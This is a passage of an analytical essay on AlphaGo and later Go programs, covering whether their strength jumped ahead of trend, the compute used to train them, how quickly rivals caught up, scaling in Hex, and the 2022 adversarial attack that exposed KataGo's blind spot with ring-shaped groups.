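| Musk, in MedCity News | Yes, his main point | Yes: “six to nine months” | Yes | No |
| UnHerd, December 2017 | Not discussed | Yes: four hours, with the wrong opponent | Yes | No |

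## Did the strength of Go programs really jump?

The record of earlier Go programs' strength is patchy. It shows that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, but estimates of its lead range from about one year to more than twenty. The estimate depends on which version of AlphaGo you measure, which older program you start from and how fast you think the field had been improving. For the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, five to eight years is the easiest estimate to defend.

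### The climb before AlphaGo

Go players below dan level hold kyu ranks, which count down from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, one step below 1 dan. Each amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. With enough handicap stones, even a weak program can play an interesting game against a strong human.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and fifteen years later the best programs still played like novices. The most useful early measure of their progress is the Ing Cup, a contest that ran until 2000. The winning program then played teenagers training to become professionals, with bigger prizes for wins at smaller handicaps. Katja Grace compiled the results in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and found that programs gained a bit under a stone a year, but unevenly. The winning handicap fell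 from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three-year period.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 with his program Crazy Stone, improved Go programs across the field. The forum user pookpooi (2017), in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, credited the method with a jump of five ranks, from 7 kyu to 2 kyu, and later fine-tuning with six more. This is one player's rough tally, but it fits the ranks that programs earned on KGS, the online Go server. Zen, a commercial Japanese program, reached 5 dan there in 2011. Crazy Stone held 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. Grace estimated that one version of Zen improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

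Games against professionals show a similar climb. In 2010 a program beat a professional with seven handicap stones. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with four in 2013. A year later Crazy Stone played a match without handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

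By 2014 the best programs were roughly level with very strong amateurs. Their progress had also slowed, with the top KGS rank among programs rising by only one dan in two or three years. Around the end of 2015 progress sped up again as programmers outside DeepMind added neural networks. Facebook's program darkforest, the work of one or two people, climbed two or three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

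### Two forecasts from much the same trend

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, at that rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, about seven years earlier than he had projected.

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita also extrapolated the trend and expected programs to overtake humans in four years. AlphaGo did so about a year later than he forecast.

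Two people extrapolated the past progress of Go programs to predict when one would beat the champion, and their dates were nine years apart. Part of the difference must come from how far behind they thought the programs were. Bostrom's numbers put the champion about ten dan above the programs of 2014, yet Zen and Crazy Stone had already beaten the 9-dan professionals Takemiya and Ishida when given four stones. Both men were in their sixties, so a reigning champion would have been further ahead than they were, but ten ranks seems too many.

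### How many years was the jump worth?

A more systematic approach comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in many technologies that the group kept updating until 2020. It sizes a jump like this:

size in years = (new record − old record) / yearly rate − years since the old record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It also asks whether a jump is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

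Go isn't among the group's 21 finished case studies, but DeepMind's ratings are enough for a rough one. DeepMind (2017) rated Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo, the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo at 3,144 and the Lee Sedol version at 3,739, all on the same scale.

The yearly rate of improvement is harder to work out because older records give ranks rather than Elo ratings. Silver and colleagues treated one amateur dan on KGS as worth roughly 230 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 79% of games. Gaining one dan a year therefore means gaining about 230 points a year. Between 2011 and 2014, the rate was closer to half a dan a year, or about 115 points.

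The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144, about 1,240 points above Crazy Stone's 1,900. At 230 points per year, that gain equals 5.4 years of progress. Almost no elapsed time needs to be subtracted, because Crazy Stone was still a leading program in 2015. The table shows the same calculation for other choices.

| Program measured | Starting point | Gain in Elo | Jump at one dan a year | Jump at half a dan a year |
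|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on the smallest hardware tested, 2015 | Crazy Stone | 300 | 1 year | 3 years |
| AlphaGo (Fan version), October 2015 | Crazy Stone | 1,240 | 5 years | 11 years |
| AlphaGo (Lee version), March 2016 | Crazy Stone | 1,840 | 8 years | 16 years |
| AlphaGo (Lee version), March 2016 | Fan version | 595 | 2 years | 5 years |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Lee version | 1,120 | 4 years | 9 years |
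| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Crazy Stone | 2,960 | 12 years | 24 years |

Whether the strength of Go programs jumped depends heavily on the starting point for the comparison. AI Impacts compares each new record with the previous one. By that rule, and assuming a prior rate of one dan a year, no single version of AlphaGo reaches the ten-year threshold. But between October 2015 and January 2017, the best program made about thirteen years' worth of progress at the old rate. That gain can be counted as one jump or three smaller ones.

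The answer also depends on how much of DeepMind's work outsiders could see. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on this argument, raises the questions of whether strength also jumped inside the company and how good its second-best design was. If DeepMind had unpublished versions between Crazy Stone's level and AlphaGo's, the apparent jump would have been a series of smaller steps.

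Hardware matters just as much. On the smallest set-up DeepMind tested, AlphaGo's rating was only about 2,200, which removes most of the October 2015 jump. Grace had found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. At the rates in the table, one doubling equals five to ten months of ordinary progress, and AlphaGo ran on far more machines than its rivals.

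Two other results support the figure of about five years without relying on Crazy Stone's rating. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that the program, running on a single powerful machine, won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. By the Elo formula, that record implies a gap of about 1,080 points, or 4.7 years at one dan a year. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single loss, and some of the opponents were weaker than others. But AlphaGo also beat those programs after giving them four free moves at the start, so it was at least about four ranks stronger.

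AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol, without a handicap, on 15 March 2016. Eight days later, another Go program, Zen, received a three-stone handicap and beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi.

### Ratings from different pools

All of these calculations use ratings from DeepMind's own pool of players, but many popular accounts compared ratings from different pools. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) compared Ke Jie's rating of about 3,700 with AlphaGo Zero's of almost 5,200, and called the difference an astonishingly large step up from the best human. It then compared that difference with the 600 points separating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen from the best chess programs.

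Ke Jie's rating came from games between human professionals, while AlphaGo Zero's came mostly from games between programs. Adding 500 points to every human professional's rating would not change the predictions for their games against each other, but it would shrink the 1,500-point gap between Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero by a third. Taken literally, a 1,500-point gap means that Ke Jie would win about one game in 5,600. That may be roughly right, but we can't establish that from these two ratings.

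Even on a single list, ratings can fall when the programs have not become weaker. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one chess list lost around 200 points at once, and Grace concluded that the list had probably changed its methods. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the drop was equal to about four years of progress.

### Chess and other technologies

Chess has much better records than Go. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs for decades, using thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump on that list between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The only jump it highlights, in 2008, equalled four years. That jump coincided with both the arrival of a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, and the association's move to faster computers. Elsewhere, AI Impacts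 dates what looks like the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, so measuring a jump takes some judgement even with good data.

AlphaZero might seem to spoil this picture. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, the author had used the straight line of chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power and algorithms can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that AlphaZero was missing from the graph. It would probably have changed little. DeepMind's own chart put AlphaZero just below 3,500 in 2017, as AI Impacts read it, and the top program on the Swedish list had 3,529 in 2019. (Those are different pools again, so the match is only approximate.)

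Other readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality, and they had a point. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year. You can call that linear or exponential, depending on whether you count points or odds. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the trend you expect. For example, AI Impacts found that the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress if you expect linear or exponential growth, and none if you expect hyperbolic growth, which accelerates faster than exponential growth.

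Across its case studies, AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. Large, robust jumps were much less common, and all of them came from just ten events. AI Impacts treats these figures as roughly an upper bound for technology in general, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The biggest jumps were far larger than anything in Go. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

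Even Master's 24 years, the largest figure in the table, would count as only a moderate jump. Go also looks unusual next to other results in AI. AI Impacts compared AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, with the previous two years of the same competition and found that it was not a ten-year jump.

AI Impacts has not measured how large a jump AlphaZero was. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it repeats a claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games, but adds that it had not investigated this. Its main doubt was whether anyone had been trying to improve on that measure beforehand.

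### Were the experts ten years out?

The summary of the first AlphaGo paper, by Silver and colleagues, calls beating a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". When the paper came out in January 2016, Yudkowsky took this to mean that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. But the remark only described what people expected and didn't depend on a trend line.

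In 2014 a journalist asked Coulom, a leading expert on computer Go, when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. He said “maybe ten years”, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. A program did it more than eight years sooner than that.

Other experts disagreed with Coulom, as Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016, before the Lee Sedol match. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion about Go, but in 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage and several others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic. Brundage also reported that a gathering of experts on game AI had agreed that a serious effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress.

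Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was impressive, that it surprised some well-informed people, and that its reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. But that schedule was based on the results of small teams with modest computers, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and more computing power than anyone had reported using for Go. He argued that after allowing for effort, hardware and data, it isn't obvious that AlphaGo broke the trend.

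His explanation of the jump is convincing, but I would still count the advance as a jump. If you adjust a trend for effort after the fact, you can explain away almost any sudden advance. Someone watching the ratings in the summer of 2015 would have seen the top rating rise by five years' worth of progress in one step.

Forecasts from the time show how surprised people were. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. DeepMind had already beaten Fan Hui but hadn't announced it. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), forecasters gave a 30% chance before the news and 90% after it. People who thought the feat was ten years off would not have given it a 30% chance of happening in the coming year.

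Go players' predictions were less accurate. In a forum poll in January 2016, 71% of voters expected Lee Sedol to win and 19% expected AlphaGo to. One voter later pointed out that they had very little information. On the eve of the match, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance. After it won the first two games, 73 people on Metaculus gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one of the remaining three. He won the fourth.

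Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee. When others looked up the 65% figures, he answered that those covered everyone on the sites and that he had meant only the superforecasters.

Forecasters became less surprised by AlphaGo as it moved further ahead of the trend. The Fan Hui result surprised them, and AlphaGo was then about five years ahead. By March 2016 it was about eight years ahead, and most of them expected it to beat Lee.

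### The missing amateur years

The argument over Go's history continues. Issawiki quotes Yudkowsky as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, yet “broke trends on Go performance”. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, used Go as an example in *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superhuman AI.

In the discussion of the essay, someone suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from being too weak to train against to being far better than any human training partner. A commenter disagreed, saying that Zen was already stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists in 2011 and that they knew people who had trained with it. The commenter thought that by 2014 Zen was useful even to players preparing for professional qualification, and that Lee Sedol could probably have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015.

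The *Superintelligence FAQ* says that Go programs went from "dumber than children" to better than any human in eighteen years, and from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming champion in six months. One commenter accepted this as accurate but objected that it skips 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as strong as the best amateurs. Leaving those years out makes progress look more sudden than it was.

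Go programs did not cross the whole human range in a sudden jump. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that they took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Only the last stretch, from the level of the best amateurs to that of the best professionals, was fast, taking two or three years.

But the amateur years also make that last stretch look more abrupt, because progress slowed between 2011 and 2015. If programs had kept improving by one dan a year, AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui would be a jump of about five years' progress, but at their actual pace, something like half that, it was about eleven.

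Another commenter suggested that the jump came from a lack of money in the field. On this view, if strong Go programs had been worth a lot, somebody would have built them sooner, and progress from amateur to champion level would have taken longer. This can't be tested directly, but it fits Grace's 2013 finding that individuals, pairs and university groups were writing most of the Go programs.

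## How much of the gain came from computing power?

If a lack of money had been holding Go programs back, DeepMind's gains should have come with an unusually large computing bill, and they did. The number people quote most often is misleading because it covers only the chips a program uses to search for moves during a match, not the chips used to train it beforehand. AlphaGo Zero trained on well over a thousand times as many chips as it used in a match.

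### Four chips to play, thousands to train

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky began his list of the program's striking features with the fact that it "uses 4 TPUs". TPUs, or tensor processing units, are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The figure is correct for match play. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero and Master each played on a single machine with four TPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 TPUs spread over many machines, and the version that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs, the graphics processors that most researchers use for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 with a twelfth as many chips, so more hardware during play can't explain the score.

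For training, Silver and colleagues mention 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers for adjusting the network's weights, but they don't say how many machines played the self-play games. One four-TPU machine took about 0.4 seconds per move, so in three days it could make 648,000 moves, or about 3,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, works out the missing number:

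1. At about 211 moves per game, 4.9 million games come to roughly a billion moves.
2. At 0.4 seconds each, those moves take about 115,000 machine-hours.
3. Finishing them in 72 hours takes about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs.
4. Google was renting out TPUs for $6.50 an hour in March 2018, so the three-day run would have cost an outsider about $3 million.

The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, which takes about twice as long per move. That puts the cost at about $35 million. It also implies that roughly 5,700 TPUs ran throughout, so DeepMind probably used a cluster of about the same size as in the shorter run and ran it for longer.

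DeepMind itself paid much less than $35 million for that run, because its parent company made the chips and cloud prices include the seller's profit. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, spreads the purchase price of the hardware over two years and charges each training run only for the time it used. By that method, the most expensive run up to mid-2022 was for Minerva, a Google language model, at $3.27 million. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero must therefore be less than a tenth of the blog post's. Epoch AI warns that any one of its estimates could be several times too high or too low. Neither method counts salaries or the experiments that came before the final run.

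### What four hours of chess cost

In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. It overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours. Self-play had by then taken 20,000 chip-hours, which would have been more than two years of work for a single chip. Self-play took about five chip-years in the full nine-hour chess run and about nineteen in the 34-hour Go run.

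AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If it played its 44 million games at an even pace, it had finished about 19 million by then. That is roughly a hundred times the 180,000 or so games a person would play at ten a day for fifty years.

Halfway through its three-day training run, after about 2.5 million games, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that a human would need about 300 years to play that many games. That is right for someone playing one game an hour around the clock, but at ten games a day it would take nearly 700 years.

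The famous four hours therefore reflect the size of DeepMind's cluster as much as its algorithm. Self-play games are independent, so 500 chips could have played the same games in about forty hours. But even DeepMind had limits. Silver and colleagues note that they did not repeat the effort put into Master and AlphaGo Zero, which ultimately trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to pass the Lee Sedol version.

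| Program | Chips in a match | Chips for self-play | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4 TPUs | About 6,400 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 4 TPUs | About 5,700 TPUs (estimate) | 40 days | 29 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 TPUs | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 44 million |
| AlphaZero, Go (preprint) | 4 TPUs | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million |

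### The record of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, so it can be compared across systems that ran on different chips for different lengths of time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated training compute for the best-known results in the field. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

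OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations over five or six days on two graphics cards. Multiplying that by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10^23 operations for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three.

Faster chips explain only part of that growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results on its chart had used between one and eight GPUs. Self-play is unusually easy to spread across many machines because they can play separate games without waiting for each other, and OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public example of this. Carey pointed out that the computing power a dollar could buy was growing several times more slowly than the size of the largest experiments. Companies were covering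 the difference with bigger budgets, which can't grow indefinitely.

Epoch AI has published two figures for the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, and they differ by a factor of more than 150. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models trained with more than 10^23 operations, over ten times more than any earlier model. The first language model it lists at that scale is Google's Meena, from 2020. But Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20 operations. It gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, 3.1 × 10^23, nearly 500 times as many.

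The two figures seem to differ because only one includes self-play, and the published details are enough to check this. The network in the 40-day run needs about 3.4 × 10^10 operations to evaluate one position. A training step takes about three times as many operations per position because it also calculates how to change the weights.

training the network: 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20

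playing the games: 29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23

The computing estimate for training the network matches the current table exactly. Self-play took about 500 times as much computing as training the network, which makes AlphaGo Zero's total about the same as that of GPT-3, released two and a half years later. The self-play estimate is rough because the average game length is an assumption, but it is within about a factor of two of OpenAI's figure.

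Which number is better depends on the question. If you want to know what DeepMind spent, self-play has to count, because it was nearly the whole expense. If you want to compare AlphaGo Zero with a language model, there is a case for leaving it out. People had already written the text that GPT-3 learned from, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to make its own examples. (Either way, the record has long since moved on. The table gives xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1,500 times AlphaGo Zero's larger total.)

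The Go programs also distort the trend. OpenAI's trend line looked steep partly because it ended on AlphaGo Zero, which was far above its neighbours. Epoch AI's 2023 cost study found that spending on the largest training runs had grown only about 1.6-fold a year since late 2015, compared with about threefold for notable systems in general. Growth looked slow there partly because Master and AlphaGo Zero had been so expensive that later records looked modest beside them.

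### How long did DeepMind's lead last?

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view that no single laboratory would pull far ahead of the rest. He wrote that if nobody else could build such a program, Google had chips that weren't generally available, DeepMind had rare skill at making known ideas work, or both. Other groups soon tested both explanations by trying to build similar programs.

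Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had a strong Go program called Fine Art before AlphaGo Zero was public. Fine Art won the main computer Go tournament in Japan in March 2017, a year after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. AlphaGo Master had beaten him without a handicap eight months earlier.

Facebook researchers rebuilt AlphaZero and released the result, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018, seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) called DeepMind's work "very difficult, if not impossible" to reproduce because it needed more computing power than most researchers could get and no code or models were available. The Facebook team used 2,000 GPUs and no TPUs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

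Leela Zero, which the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in late 2017, relied on volunteers instead of a data centre. They ran self-play games on their own computers and pooled the results. *Learning to Play* also mentions PhoenixGo, a reimplementation by another team at Tencent.

KataGo brought the largest reduction in computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, a fiftyfold saving over comparable methods. This is consistent with the published figures for the two systems. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 28,000 GPU-days, which is about 55 times the 513 GPU-days KataGo needed to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* credits KataGo with a gain of "several orders of magnitude", but a factor of 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

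Much of the saving came from using search more selectively. A self-play program needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game has only one result, but it needs deep searches to learn which moves are good. AlphaGo Zero ran a full 1,600-step search on every move. KataGo runs a full search on a random minority of moves and searches the rest quickly, so that it finishes more games. It also trains its network to predict facts about the game besides the winner.

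Wu also added some knowledge of Go. KataGo's inputs mark stones that a ladder could capture, a pattern that AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training. According to Wu, much of the speedup came from changes that weren't specific to Go, but the Go-specific ones added more. The general changes may not carry over to every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but cautions that chess may benefit from more searched positions, while Go benefits from more finished games. The later of KataGo's strongest networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days.

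The special chips clearly didn't keep others from building similar programs. Facebook built one without them in seven months, and Wu needed only a small cluster to build one sixteen months after DeepMind's paper. DeepMind's lead over its nearest rivals in Go was therefore probably a year or two. A more exact estimate is hard because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could play the copies against it.

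The evidence on expertise is weaker, because DeepMind published much of its own. Its papers set out the network design, the training loop and the loss function, and copying a published method is much easier than finding one. Fine Art's early success suggests that rivals could make progress without the AlphaGo Zero paper, but Tencent had the 2016 AlphaGo paper to work from. A laboratory that published nothing might have stayed ahead for longer, but we can't tell from Go how much longer.

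### Strength and computing power in Hex

DeepMind trained too few programs to show how strength depends on computing power when the method stays the same. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder in small steps. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave the ratings a fixed upper limit.

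Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Saving copies at intervals during training produced 2,800 players, which met one another in about 700 million games. All of this took about 600 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. The main results were:

- Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program approached perfect play. With twice its opponent's compute, a program won about two games in three.
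- Each extra row on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. It multiplied the compute needed to do any better than random play by four.
- Results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones added more small boards.
- With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing during the game.

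Jones had wondered whether strength would rise in sudden spikes, which might mean a network had hit on some key insight, but it didn't. The two-in-three result matches a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. Jones took this as a hint that a program's strength in Hex might come from the size of its stock of strategies, but warned that the match could be a coincidence and that Hex's simple rules might make it unusually smooth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. None of these studies tested full-sized Go.

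Playing strength can rise smoothly with compute and still jump suddenly over time. If a laboratory multiplies its training compute by ten in one step, a slope like the one in Hex gives a rating gain of 500 points, even though the relation between compute and strength is unchanged. An observer who sees only the dates and ratings would call this a discontinuity.

The trade-off between training and playing may also help explain how AlphaGo Zero could play on only four chips. In Hex, extra training can replace most of the search during a game. If Go works in a similar way, DeepMind had moved much of the computing from the match to training.

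### Spending and method

Much of AlphaGo's strength in the October 2015 match against Fan Hui came from the computing power it used during play. On the smallest set-up that DeepMind tested, about three-quarters of its lead over Crazy Stone disappeared. But one powerful machine was enough to beat the other leading programs almost every time. The neural networks needed decent hardware to play well, but most of the benefit from adding hardware came well before 176 GPUs.

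Method looks more important in the step from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Zero. The rating rose by 1,446 points while the number of chips used during play fell from 48 to four. In DeepMind's test of four network designs, better design alone added about 1,200 points. Silver and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the merged network, which needs less computation per evaluation and so allows more search in the same time.

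That test leaves out the cost of the data, however. All four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had produced after 72 hours of self-play on thousands of chips. The test therefore shows how much a better design can gain from expensive games, but not how strong that design would have been without them. DeepMind's comparison with human games gives some idea of the cost, since the self-taught network needed up to a day to overtake the one trained on human games. At the blog post's rental prices, that day of self-play cost about $1 million, and it replaced games that people had already played on a public server.

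Spending and method are also hard to separate because the method made the spending possible. Most AI researchers in 2014 couldn't have made good use of 5,000 chips in a single training run, even if someone had given them the chips. Self-play with tree search could use nearly any number, and DeepMind's parent company would supply them. The training compute was more than ten times that of any earlier system, but by Grace's figures the older Go programs gained too little from each doubling of computing power to have achieved the same result with a larger budget.

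KataGo suggests how much sooner DeepMind's spending produced a superhuman Go program. By early 2019, better methods had cut the cost of such a program about fiftyfold, to an amount that a single developer with a well-funded employer could afford. Without DeepMind's thousands of chips, a small team might have built one around then. That is probably the earliest plausible date, because KataGo's developer, David Wu, started from the training method that DeepMind had developed and published.

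## Were the Go programs superhuman in every position?

The Go programs that outsiders could examine were not superhuman in every position. Anyone can download one of them, KataGo, and play it as often as they like. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit its mistakes by playing it about a million times. That program beats KataGo in nearly every game but loses to human novices.

### Training against a frozen copy

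In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, but the adversary learned only from its own so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When its tree search looked ahead to KataGo's reply, it used KataGo's own network to choose the move. The researchers could run that network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

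The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak published versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against the strongest with more and more search.

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of what KataGo had needed, and it won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It claimed one corner and left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search and estimating its chance of winning at over 99.5%, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost most of its territory because of how the scoring rules for computer Go treat stray stones. This worked in 99.9% of games, but we learn little about Go from it. It stopped working once KataGo searched even 32 positions before each move, and a rule against passing too early blocked it completely.

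The researchers added that rule to KataGo and trained again. The second adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training. (A later estimate makes it 10%.) It also beat the original KataGo, without the passing trick and at search depths where no human could compete:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (first choice of the network) | 1,000 | 100% |
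| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best humans at around 128 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical fix. The researchers gave KataGo a billion simulations in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

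### The ring

The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, it could have saved the ring of stones at any time until move 189. They thought someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving moves.

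Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects the cause is that the network adds up a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would keep circling, and the network would count the same liberties many times. The evidence fits this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. When the researchers swapped one or two stones to break a ring, without changing which groups were safe or what the best move was, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A likely reason training hadn't fixed this, Gleave told the Financial Times (2023), is that the tactic is rare, so the programs hadn't seen enough similar games.

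### A strong player that loses to weak ones

Wang, a Go novice, beat the second adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. His margins against the first were over 250 points, according to *Human games*, the researchers' online record of the matches. The second adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

No single Elo rating can predict both the adversary's results against KataGo and its results against people. Its 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, while its results against people put it thousands of points below. Researchers had expected such loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to become rare among strong Go players. They probably are rare in normal play, but DeepMind's ratings came mostly from games among its own programs, and those games couldn't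 have revealed a weakness that the programs shared.

### Human players and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, a version of KataGo that other people had set up, and won again after giving it nine handicap stones. The help mentioned in Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, came entirely before the games.

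Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art. A person who understood the idea could adapt it, but the adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would make.

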